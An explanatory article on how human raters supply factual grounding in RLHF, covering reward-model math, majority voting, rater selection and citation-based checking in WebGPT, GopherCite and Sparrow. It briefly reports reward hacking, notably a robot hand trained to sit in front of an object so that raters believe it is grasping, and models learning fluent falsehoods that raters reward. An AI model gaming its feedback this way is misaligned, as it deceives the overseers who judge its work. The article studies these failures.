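# The manual work that keeps human feedback factually accurate in AI alignment training

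## How human judgements train a model, and where facts enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it to turn a system that only continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. It is also one of the main practical tools of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the method's current form to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues. They used it on simulated robots and Atari games, and researchers later applied it to text.

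The judgements come from raters, people paid by a developer or contracting firm to read model answers and say which is better. Raters make factual mistakes, and these affect the model. If a rater misses a false date in a fluent paragraph, the paragraph is treated as a good answer in training, and the model becomes a little more likely to write others like it. Factual grounding is the degree to which a judgement depends on whether an answer is true rather than on how it looks. The training method does not provide this grounding, so people have to provide it by choosing and teaching raters, looking up sources, settling disputes, writing answer keys and auditing the programs that grade answers automatically.

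### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Pretraining gives it a great deal of knowledge but no particular tendency to use it to answer questions. The text also contains errors, and a model that predicts text well will reproduce the common ones.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned the language model GPT-3 into the assistant InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts (user requests). Factual accuracy already matters at this stage, because the model imitates a contractor's mistakes as readily as the rest of the answer.

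The contractors then ranked model-written answers from best to worst, with between four and nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Each pair is a preference comparison, a rater's choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number estimating how much raters would like the answer.

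Reinforcement learning came last, on about 31,000 prompts for which no person supplied any label. The language model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. Leaving aside an optional term for pretraining text, the algorithm maximised

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here r is the score of answer y to prompt x, π is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, and π₀ is the probability that the earlier, imitation-trained model gives to it. The subtracted term keeps the model in training close to the earlier one, so that it does not drift towards odd answers that the reward model overrates. The coefficient β sets how strongly the term does this. The term measures only how far the model has moved, not whether its answers are true. If the reward model has learned to overrate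 a certain kind of falsehood, it will do so in every answer it scores.

Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so the method worked well by the measure it was built on. It also improved factual accuracy on tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only what the supplied text contains. InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time on these tasks, against 41% for GPT-3. These are about the easiest tasks on which to catch an invention, because the rater has the source on the screen.

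Developers have since varied this process by repeating the comparisons on newer versions of the model and using AI systems for some of the judgements. Some methods, the best known being direct preference optimisation, train on comparisons without a separate reward model. For mathematics and code, a program can often compute the reward by running a test or comparing the result with a reference answer. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that nobody outside the companies knows how much of the preference data for the latest models comes from humans and how much from AI.

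### What the reward model learns from a choice

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If r_A = 2 and r_B = 1, then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the chance is 1/1.37, or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. So there is no score above which an answer is acceptable, let alone true. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, perhaps just "less incorrect", and that every answer shown may be wrong.

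Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices more probable. The size of each correction depends on one minus the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the correction is 0.27 if the rater picks A and 0.73 if the rater picks B. So if A is the true answer and the reward model already ranks it higher, a mistaken vote for B moves the scores more than a correct vote for A does.

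Isolated errors of this kind average out over many comparisons, but consistent ones remain. Suppose that on some class of questions 60% of raters choose the false answer. If the reward model can fit those questions freely, it learns scores for which the formula gives 60%, so the false answer scores higher by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. The reward model has not malfunctioned, because it accurately represents the raters. Developers usually test reward models by this same standard. Ouyang and colleagues reported accuracies of 72.4% for raters whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% for raters outside it, where accuracy meant correctly predicting people's preferences.

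### Taste and fact in the same click

Some judgements have no right answer, such as whether a recipe should be three lines long or include the history of the dish, while others do, such as whether the oven temperature will cook the chicken. A preference comparison usually involves both kinds. For example, a rater might compare two answers about a medicine, one warm and well organised but with the wrong dose, the other curt but with the right dose. The rater makes a single choice, and the reward model receives that choice without the reasons for it. Finer scales do not help much, since developers commonly reduce even an eight-point scale to a binary choice before training.

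For their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put truth and harmlessness above helpfulness on most tasks, but a much more helpful answer could still win if it was only slightly less truthful and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. When collecting the training data, the same team had told raters to put helpfulness first. Raters also had a separate box to tick for made-up content, but the team trained the reward model only on the rankings. A reward model cannot work out from such rankings how much truth a rater gave up for how much help. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) gives one indication of how raters weigh the two, finding that factual errors affected their overall scores much less than refusals to answer did.

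The mixture also shows in how raters disagree. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) proposes calling disagreement noise when it hides a true label, as with inattention or unclear guidelines, and signal when raters must draw on their own beliefs and experience. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined which kind occurs in two real datasets. Raters diverged on 39% of the roughly 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, which had four raters per pair, and on 24% of the roughly 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, which had three to five. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded why raters had disagreed, allowing more than one cause per pair.

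| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors, inventions or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Most disagreement, then, concerns taste or how to read the request, but a sizeable minority involves something that is wrong. The percentages are approximate, because three of the researchers agreed only moderately when they sorted the same examples independently (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and reaches 1 at perfect agreement, was just under 0.6). The table also covers only pairs on which raters disagreed. If every rater missed the same false claim, the pair would count as agreement and be left out, so the last row doesn't estimate how often raters miss factual errors.

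Developers typically train on the majority choice, which works poorly for disputes over either taste or fact. Zhang and colleagues found that the resulting reward models favoured one answer about as decisively where raters had disagreed as where they had agreed, so a difference of taste looks like a difference in quality. Keeping every vote represents differences of taste better, but on a question of fact it also preserves the mistaken votes.

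### Extension, evidence and authority

A rater's role determines whether a factual slip counts as an error. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. Under *evidence*, raters supply independent information, either about some fact or about what a community believes or prefers. Under *authority*, raters settle the matter because, as a representative sample of the public, they have a claim to decide it.

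Accuracy in the ordinary sense applies to judgements that serve as evidence about facts. Coyne's example is a medication dosage. The correct dosage does not depend on what anyone believes, and designers are usually no better placed to know it than a suitable rater. A developer should therefore choose raters who know the subject, ask them whether a statement is true given what they know, and treat agreement among them as some sign that they are converging on the facts. These methods do not suit questions of authority, where raters should be selected at random and dissent is part of the result, or the choice between an excited and a neutral tone, which Coyne leaves mainly to the designers. A harder case is whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election. Coyne grants that there is a fact of the matter, but treats whether the model should state it or decline as a separate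 question, to be settled by authority.

Coyne reasonably classes InstructGPT as extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected raters partly for agreement with their own labels, with a soft cutoff at 75%. Under extension, accuracy matters indirectly, through what the designers want. If they want truth, raters should be good at finding it, which is a different skill from guessing what the designers think.

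Coyne also treats testing raters against designers' gold labels (verdicts produced with extra care and treated as correct) as a clear mark of extension. This seems hasty for factual questions. Such a test measures conformity when the label rests on the designer's impression, but if the label comes from a published dosage table, the test measures whether the rater knows or can find the dosage, regardless of who entered the label.

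Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own raters, instructions and method of counting. He concedes that this takes more computing and doesn't settle how to weigh the dimensions against one another. But each rater already weighs them privately when giving a single overall preference, and separate judgements would at least let the developer see that weighting.

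### What majority voting can repair

Coyne allows that a simple majority may be defensible for objective facts, based on Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters err independently and each is more likely right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as voters are added. For example, if five raters independently judge a claim, each with a 75% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. That total combines the chances that exactly three are right (26.4%), exactly four (39.6%) and all five (23.7%).

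Now suppose the claim is a plausible falsehood that many educated people believe, so each rater is right only 40% of the time. The raters still vote independently. The same sum gives 23.0% + 7.7% + 1.0%, so the majority is right about 32% of the time, less often than a single rater. With 25 raters, the majority is right 99.7% of the time on the easier claim and about 15% of the time on the plausible falsehood. Extra votes remove independent errors but worsen shared errors, which are mistakes that many raters make on the same item.

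In a mixed batch, gains on the items raters usually get right can hide the damage majority voting does on the others. Suppose each rater is right 85% of the time on 80% of the items and 40% of the time on the rest. A single rater gets 76% of the batch right, and a majority vote of five raters gets 84%. A panel of 25 gets 83%, and larger panels fall towards 80%, because they become nearly certain to get the remaining fifth of the items wrong. Training on majority labels also strengthens the reward model's preference for the false answer. With individual votes, the false answer in the earlier example led by 0.41 on the reward model's scale. If five raters vote and only the winner goes into the data, the false answer wins 68% of the time, and its lead grows to about 0.77.

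Casper and colleagues list common misconceptions, cognitive biases and false memories among the causes of faulty labels, and warn that raters' mistakes can be correlated. The clearest measurements come from panels of AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the majority vote of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, where Condorcet reasoning, which assumes independent votes, predicted about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right in 90.9% of cases, against a predicted 99.99%, and item difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that, in up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, treating AI votes as independent produces a statistically significant winner where a test that allows for correlated votes finds none. Mixing different kinds of judges helped. Human raters may be less alike than language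 models, but the judgements of five people hired through one vendor and trained on the same instructions are probably not independent either.

### Where people check facts by hand

Correcting an error that raters share takes information from outside the panel, and in a present-day pipeline people supply it at several points. Before rating starts, researchers and data vendors write the rater instructions, which define what counts as truthful and how much a false statement should lower the rating of an otherwise good answer. During rating, raters look up claims in sources, or check that a source the model cites supports the sentence attached to it. Researchers or senior raters prepare gold labels, mix those items into the work to measure each rater's accuracy, and settle disputed cases. Where a program does the scoring, specialists write answer keys for questions with a definite result and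 rubrics (lists of criteria, often written by an expert in the field) for longer answers. People then audit the automated graders by checking a sample of their verdicts against the evidence, and correct the grader or the key where it is wrong. Little is known about how much of this any one company does. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and adds that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

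## Choosing, instructing and checking raters, from 2017

### A hand in front of the camera

Raters in the earliest of these experiments needed no outside knowledge. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked in which clip better things happened. Contractors could also answer "tie" or "can't tell", and they took three to five seconds per pair on average. Their instructions were a one- or two-sentence description of the task and a short guide to good and bad behaviour. Those rating Atari clips first had to play the game for five minutes, because newcomers often couldn't tell from short clips what the game was about.

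The team expected some careless answers, so in its formula for raters' choices it assumed that 10% were random. The predicted chance of choosing the better clip could therefore never exceed 95% (90% plus half of the random 10%). Human error did seem to make the feedback slightly less useful. On most Atari games, human feedback worked as well as or slightly worse than the same number of answers from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true score. Often it worked about as well as 40% fewer answers from that program.

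Allowing for random mistakes doesn't correct an error that every rater makes. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement of this research, describes a robot that was being trained to grasp objects. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters saw a flat image, which doesn't show the distance between hand and object, so a hand in front of an object can look the same as a hand gripping it. Raters therefore rewarded both, and the robot had no reason to learn to grasp, which was harder.

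The researchers solved this by drawing thick white lines into the scene so that raters could judge depth, without needing better raters or a different question. More careful instructions might not have helped. Contractors on the other robot tasks read in their guides that they should judge only what they saw in the clip, and a rater who followed that rule would have voted for the fake grasp in good faith.

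### Summaries that copied

Two years later a similar problem appeared in text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Raters supplied by the data-labelling company Scale AI picked the best of four summaries. After 60,000 such judgements, the models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news.

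The researchers told raters to mark down summaries that included information missing from the source, but did not mention copying. Copying is a safe way to meet that standard. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model, and found that 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries stuck to the source. For a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. So by favouring copies, raters were at least partly favouring accuracy.

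That does not fully explain the raters' choices. They chose the copying model's summary over the human-written one for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They even preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written summary, by 97% to 3% for Reddit posts and 89% to 11% for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that raters had been judging something other than the quality the researchers had in mind. They suspected that raters mainly looked for copied text because checking whether a sentence appears in the source is quick.

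It is hard to say how much of the copying came from this shortcut, because the researchers didn't observe how raters reached their choices. Their own accuracy check also left out the human-written summaries, some of which may have deserved to lose. The starting model also affected how much was copied. When the team applied human feedback to a model already trained on human-written summaries, it copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. Raters still preferred the pure copier to this model, by 80% to 20% and 74% to 26% respectively, but the pure copier was also more accurate. Most likely, the original model sometimes copied, raters following the accuracy instruction rewarded it for doing so, and their shortcuts added to the reward.

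Scale did check its raters. A small trusted group first learned the task from the instructions and about 100 examples labelled by the researchers. When several of them agreed on an item, Scale added it to its freelancers' work as a test and removed those who did badly. But the test items all came from the original model, so they didn't reflect the increase in copied sentences in the real items as training went on. The test therefore became a poorer measure of how raters handled the summaries they were currently judging. The reward model was also learning continuously from new judgements, so by the time Scale identified a poor rater, some of that person's work might already have been used in training.

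Raters also had no way to raise an alarm. In a related experiment, a model was being trained to write cheerful text, but a coding error reversed the reward. The instructions told raters to reject sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep and didn't find out until training had finished. They suggested that any rater should be able to stop a run, as workers on a Toyota production line can.

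### Closer management

Much the same team changed its approach to raters in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They collected judgements in large batches, which left time to check them before training. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. Then they hired a few raters, discussed disagreements with them, and only after that wrote instructions for a larger group.

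New raters went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some items, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. During the main work, the researchers answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements by video call. They dismissed the weakest performers.

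Some precautions addressed specific errors. Raters wrote down what they thought each summary meant before seeing the original post, because a reader who already knows the intended meaning can easily miss an ambiguous sentence. Most batches also included comparisons between summaries from the same fixed model and summaries by human writers. A change in raters' preference between the two over the months would have shown that their standards were drifting, but the preference stayed roughly constant.

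Raters had become about as good at predicting a researcher's choice as another researcher would be. On the comparisons the researchers had labelled most heavily, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). Across the whole training set, the estimated agreement between raters and researchers was 73%, ranging from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest.

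Raters preferred the resulting models' summaries to the human-written ones, and Stiennon and colleagues checked that the models were not simply being rewarded for copying. Better management probably contributed, but the team had also moved to larger models and started from one trained on human-written summaries, a step that had already reduced copying in the 2019 experiments. Excluding raters with poor agreement afterwards did not improve the reward model, and even low-confidence judgements were better kept than dropped. The worst raters had already gone by then, so this doesn't show that selecting raters is useless.

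Accuracy here meant only that a summary matched the post, so a summary that faithfully repeated the poster's false belief was accurate. The instructions listed accuracy third among the qualities of a good summary, after capturing the essence of the post and being clear, with qualities nearer the top generally counting for more.

### What raters of chatbots did not check

When OpenAI moved from summaries to general requests with InstructGPT, raters seldom had a source text on the screen. Of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used to collect comparison data, about 9% asked the model to summarise a supplied text, extract information from it or answer questions about it. Another 12% were open questions, where the rater has to know or find the answer, and 46% asked for free writing.

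The team kept the detailed instructions, the onboarding and the shared chat room, but its screening test looked for people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text. Neither quality involves knowing whether an answer about history or medicine is right. The researchers used the separate box for made-up content to measure invention on tasks with a supplied text, and a public test, TruthfulQA, to measure the truth of open answers.

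They first asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone might use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violence. Asking whether an open-ended answer is true is similarly difficult, since a rater can seldom tell from the text alone.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, managed its raters much more loosely. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, hired people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the freelancing site Upwork, and largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. They hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more tightly controlled one. At first, about 20 workers produced some 80% of the data. The researchers read these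 workers' conversations with the model and kept the people who wrote well and on varied subjects, expecting them to judge well too. They did not select raters for agreement, and later found that raters and researchers agreed about 63% of the time.

Raters were told that "lying isn't helpful", but Bai and colleagues did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Raters often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work, though they could have found this out with a single click. Bai and colleagues call these probably among the simplest lies to debunk.

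One of its examples shows how a reward model trained on such data can favour a false answer. A user asks how US presidential elections work. One answer admits ignorance and suggests a web search. The other gives a fluent explanation, supposedly found on a government website, that there are 270 electors and a candidate needs 250 of their votes. There are actually 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 votes. The reward model scored the second answer much higher. This may be partly because Anthropic's researchers had written that answer by hand, while the reward model had trained only on answers written by models. The reward model chose correctly in 86% of all the test comparisons, but the three it got wrong with the most confidence all paired an admission of ignorance with a sophisticated but misleading answer.

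Bai and colleagues expected methods other than pure human feedback to be more effective at making models honest, and they did not see hiring better raters as the solution. Their larger models did, however, improve on TruthfulQA.

### Gold items, repeated labels and adjudication

The test questions that Scale hid among ordinary ones are gold items, meaning items with a gold label. Measuring a rater's accuracy takes many of them. A rater who is right 80% of the time in the long run will often score anywhere between 72% and 88% on 25 gold items by luck alone (the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/25), or 8 points). With 100 items, the standard error falls to 4 points. Someone has to establish each label beforehand, and the raters' answers to gold items add little new training data.

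How gold labels are produced matters more than how many gold items there are. Scale used verdicts that trusted raters agreed on as its gold labels. This is a reasonable way to catch people who click at random, but it also selects the easier items and passes on any mistake the trusted raters share.

When an item has no gold label, developers can give it to several raters. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their items to five people each, and Stiennon and colleagues drew 10 to 20% of each rater's items from a common pool. In the Stiennon study, taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the votes had been fully independent, agreement would have risen to about 81%. It may have fallen short because raters shared some errors, or because the researchers' own choices, on which they often differed, were an unreliable standard. The team normally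 collected only one judgement per comparison because it preferred more comparisons to more certain ones.

When repeated labels reveal a dispute, it can be settled by adjudication, in which another person, or the raters together, look at the item again and decide. Stiennon and colleagues give some indication of the effect of discussion. Their researchers agreed on 65 to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed with each other. Discussion can raise agreement by drawing attention to a detail that one person overlooked, but also by leading the less stubborn person to give in, and the agreement rate would be the same either way. An adjudicator therefore needs a source, as well as seniority, to settle a factual dispute.

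### What an agreement rate is worth

The published agreement rates are not directly comparable. Two people guessing between two answers agree half the time, while two people guessing among four agree a quarter of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this as follows:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce. Strictly, the chance term comes from how often each rater gives each answer. If the options appear in random order, even guessing is a fair approximation, and it gives these values:

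| Who agreed with whom | Observed | By guessing | Approximate κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit: rater and rater | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| Same study: rater and researcher | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| Same study: researcher and researcher | 61% | 25% | 0.48 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: rater and researcher | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| Same study: researcher and researcher | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
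| Ouyang and colleagues: screened raters | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Same study: unscreened raters | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues: rater and researcher | 63% | 50% | 0.26 |

The items differed in difficulty, so this is not a ranking of the teams. The correction does show that the researchers in the 2019 study, at 61%, agreed about as well as those in the 2020 study did at 73%. The raters' agreement with researchers rose much more, from 0.17 to 0.54, which fits the change in how the team managed them. (The main text of the 2019 paper puts agreement between raters and researchers on Reddit at 46%, but its appendix gives that number for pairs of raters and 38% for raters with researchers.)

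In 2019 raters also agreed with each other somewhat more than with the researchers. If raters were all taking the same shortcut, that would produce this pattern, but the margins of error are wide enough that it could be chance. In the InstructGPT figures, raters who had not taken the screening test agreed with each other more than those who had passed it, so agreement is evidently a poor guide to whether screening worked.

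The robot hand makes it possible to separate agreement from accuracy completely. Suppose that two raters watch 100 clips from late in training, when the robot has discovered its trick, and say whether it is holding the object. In 60 clips the hand is merely in front of it. The numbers are invented:

| What happened in the clip | Both say "holding" | Raters differ | Both say "not holding" |
|---|---|---|---|
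| Real grasp (20 clips) | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Hand in front of object (60 clips) | 54 | 4 | 2 |
| Obvious miss (20 clips) | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| All 100 clips | 73 | 6 | 21 |

The raters agree on 94 clips. If the six disagreements split evenly, each rater says "holding" 76 times, so chance agreement is 0.76² + 0.24², or about 64%. Kappa is then 0.84, which is excellent by the usual standards. But only 86 of their 200 verdicts, or 43%, are correct, which is below the 50% expected from flipping a coin.

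If adding the white lines reversed the middle row to 2, 4 and 54, the raters would still agree on 94 clips and kappa would still be 0.84, but 95% of their verdicts would be correct. No statistic computed from the raters' answers alone could detect the difference. Gold labels could, provided they came from the simulator's record of whether the hand was touching the object. If trusted raters had made the labels by watching the same clips, everyone would have passed the check.

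### Raters who disagree with themselves

Another check is whether a rater gives the same verdict twice. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to two existing datasets and found considerable inconsistency. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot answers out of 100, one rater gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people scored how harmful requests were, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different words. On three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

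In PluriHarms, the inconsistency shifted the overall results instead of averaging out. The more consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, although the paper's abstract presents the full 13 points as the effect of filtering. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Developers could not easily have avoided these raters when hiring, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency.

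These results concern values, not facts. No reference work gives the correct harm score for a request, so there is no way to tell how many of the 18.6% of verdicts that changed were improvements. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

The same test would be more informative on a factual question, because a rater who calls a claim true on Monday and false on Thursday has been wrong at least once. But it would miss consistent mistakes. A rater who firmly believes that 250 electors choose the president would pass by approving the false election answer every time.

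## Giving raters sources to check answers against, from 2021

Anthropic's raters had often preferred answers with dead links. A citation helps a rater only if it leads to a real text and the rater reads it. From 2021, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind built systems that showed raters a real passage beside the answer. A rater could read a few sentences and decide whether they supported the answer, instead of researching an unfamiliar question from scratch. This made checking answers to open questions more like checking summaries, where the rater already had the source text.

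### WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model received a question and a written description of the current page, and replied with a command such as searching Bing, following a link or quoting a passage. The software accepted a quotation only if the words appeared on the page, and stored it with the page's title and domain name. After browsing, the model wrote an answer from the stored passages and cited them by number. Most questions came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

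Raters compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, taking around 10 minutes per pair on average, or about 3,600 hours in total. For each pair, the rater read the first answer with its references, rated how trustworthy the sources were, and marked how well supported and how relevant each claim was. After doing the same for the second answer, the rater compared the two on several points and then overall.

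A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. The researchers did not require raters to look anything up, which they thought would be difficult and subjective. They asked raters to give the most weight to whether an answer contained unsupported information, whereas accuracy had come third in OpenAI's instructions for summaries.

The reward model was trained on just the overall rating, so checking each claim affected training only when it changed that rating. For most of the project, everything except the overall rating was optional on nine comparisons out of ten. The team also tried training the reward model to predict some of the detailed marks, but this did not noticeably improve its accuracy.

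Raters agreed with researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one person chose an answer and the other called a tie. These rates are close to those for OpenAI's summaries, although the questions covered a much wider range of topics. Nakano and colleagues argue that references improve agreement because it is easier to explain how to check a claim against a given text than how to check whether it is true. The similar rates fit that argument, but the tasks and raters differed too much for the comparison to test it properly.

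The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward score. In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred its answers to those written by people using the same browser. Other raters, who saw the answers without references, preferred them to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, whose questions are built around common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were true and informative, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. The researchers believed that WebGPT's long answers also contained fewer invented claims, but they did not test this directly because raters had trouble spotting subtle ones.

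### GopherCite

DeepMind narrowed the rater's task with GopherCite, a model described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022). GopherCite sent the question to Google Search, read long stretches of the results, and wrote a short answer followed by one quotation. While the model was writing the quotation, the software allowed only wording from the retrieved page, so the model could not invent or alter the quotation.

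The rater saw a question and two answers, each with its quotation and the page title, but no web address. The instructions told raters not to use Google Search or any other outside help. They warned that an answer might be false or even a deliberate lie, but said that the quotations were genuine extracts from Wikipedia, which raters should assume was correct.

Raters marked an answer "plausible" if it was a reasonable reply to the question, and "supported" if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They were not to mark an answer as supported if they knew it was false or if they needed any more information. They then chose the better answer and gave a reason in at least seven words. They were supposed to prefer an answer with both marks over one that didn't have both. Otherwise, they could favour the answer that was more helpful, was more fluent or gave them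 less to read.

In the first round of rater selection, 100 people with university degrees judged 20 pairs that the researchers had already judged, and the researchers kept the 24 who agreed with them at least 85% of the time. After three more rounds they had 113 raters, who supplied all the training data.

Raters found GopherCite's best answers both plausible and supported for 80% of 115 short factual questions and 67% of 121 questions from Explain Like I'm Five. Reference answers that people had chosen from Wikipedia scored 83.5% on the short questions, so even a very good system would probably fall well short of 100%. When GopherCite declined to answer the roughly one third of questions with the lowest reward scores, its results rose to about 90% on the short questions and 80% on those from Explain Like I'm Five.

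A correct answer could fail if its quotation didn't fully support it. When asked for a town in West Yorkshire on the River Aire with a rugby league team, GopherCite correctly answered Castleford. Its quotation mentioned the team but not the river or the county, so the answer was rated plausible but unsupported, as the instructions required.

### Sparrow

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) extended this approach to conversations. Sparrow, the DeepMind system it describes, could reply directly or search Google first. If it searched, the software took a passage of up to 500 characters around the extract Google returned and gave it to the model before it replied. The rater saw the same passage beside the reply. Sparrow chose what to search for but, unlike GopherCite, not which words to quote.

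Raters read the conversation and said whether the next reply should use the internet. They then saw four possible replies, two with evidence and two without, and said whether each was plausible, meaning "reasonable, on topic, could be true". For the replies with evidence, they also said whether the evidence convinced them that the reply was correct. For the other two, they said whether facts from the internet could have supported the reply. Finally, they chose the best of the four. The extra questions let the team measure separately whether Sparrow searched when it should and whether what it found supported its reply.

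When the best version of Sparrow gave evidence for a factual reply, raters found the reply plausible and supported by that evidence 78% of the time. Versions of the underlying model that were given instructions and examples but not trained on feedback scored between 61% and 70%.

Easy access to evidence also had a drawback. Training did not make Sparrow better at resisting raters who tried to make it break its rules against giving medical advice or using stereotypes. Glaese and colleagues suggest this was partly because Sparrow often found convincing web pages to support such replies. They had not blocked forums. They also say that raters often lacked the knowledge or context to judge whether a statement was faithful to its evidence.

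### Supported but false

GopherCite's answers to TruthfulQA give the clearest measurement of how often answers are supported but not true. Raters who saw the answers with their quotations marked 59.3% as plausible and supported. In a separate test, raters saw the same answers without quotations, next to lists of trusted correct answers and typical wrong ones, and rated only 22.4% as true. So at least 36.9% of all the answers, or 62% of the supported ones, were supported but not rated true. The proportion should be much lower on ordinary questions, because TruthfulQA consists of questions that people tend to get wrong.

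When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters' comments suggested that they knew such answers were not literally true. Menick and colleagues thought the deeper problem was that the format required a quotation for every answer. A model can quote the slogan to support the false answer, but it has no quotation for the true one if no web page denies that an energy drink makes people grow wings.

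WebGPT's raters could accept common knowledge without a reference, so an answer could simply deny a claim without citing a source. This may be one reason WebGPT did so much better on TruthfulQA, but the model also chose its own searches, and its raters had to consider how trustworthy the sources were.

A quotation can also mislead when the page it comes from is entirely accurate. Suppose a user asks how much of a medicine her 70-year-old father should take, and the system finds a page with these two sentences (the medicine is invented):

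> The recommended adult dose is 20 mg a day. Adults over 65 should take no more than 10 mg.

The system answers "20 mg a day" and quotes the first sentence. The quotation is exact and the father is an adult, so a rater who follows GopherCite's instructions will probably mark the answer as plausible and supported, even though it gives double the safe dose. The rater will notice the error only if he already knows the medicine or the competing answer quotes the second sentence.

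Adding raters wouldn't help, because they would all see the same incomplete quotation. GopherCite's reward model could not correct them either, because Menick and colleagues gave it the same information as the raters, including the chosen quotation but not the rest of the page.

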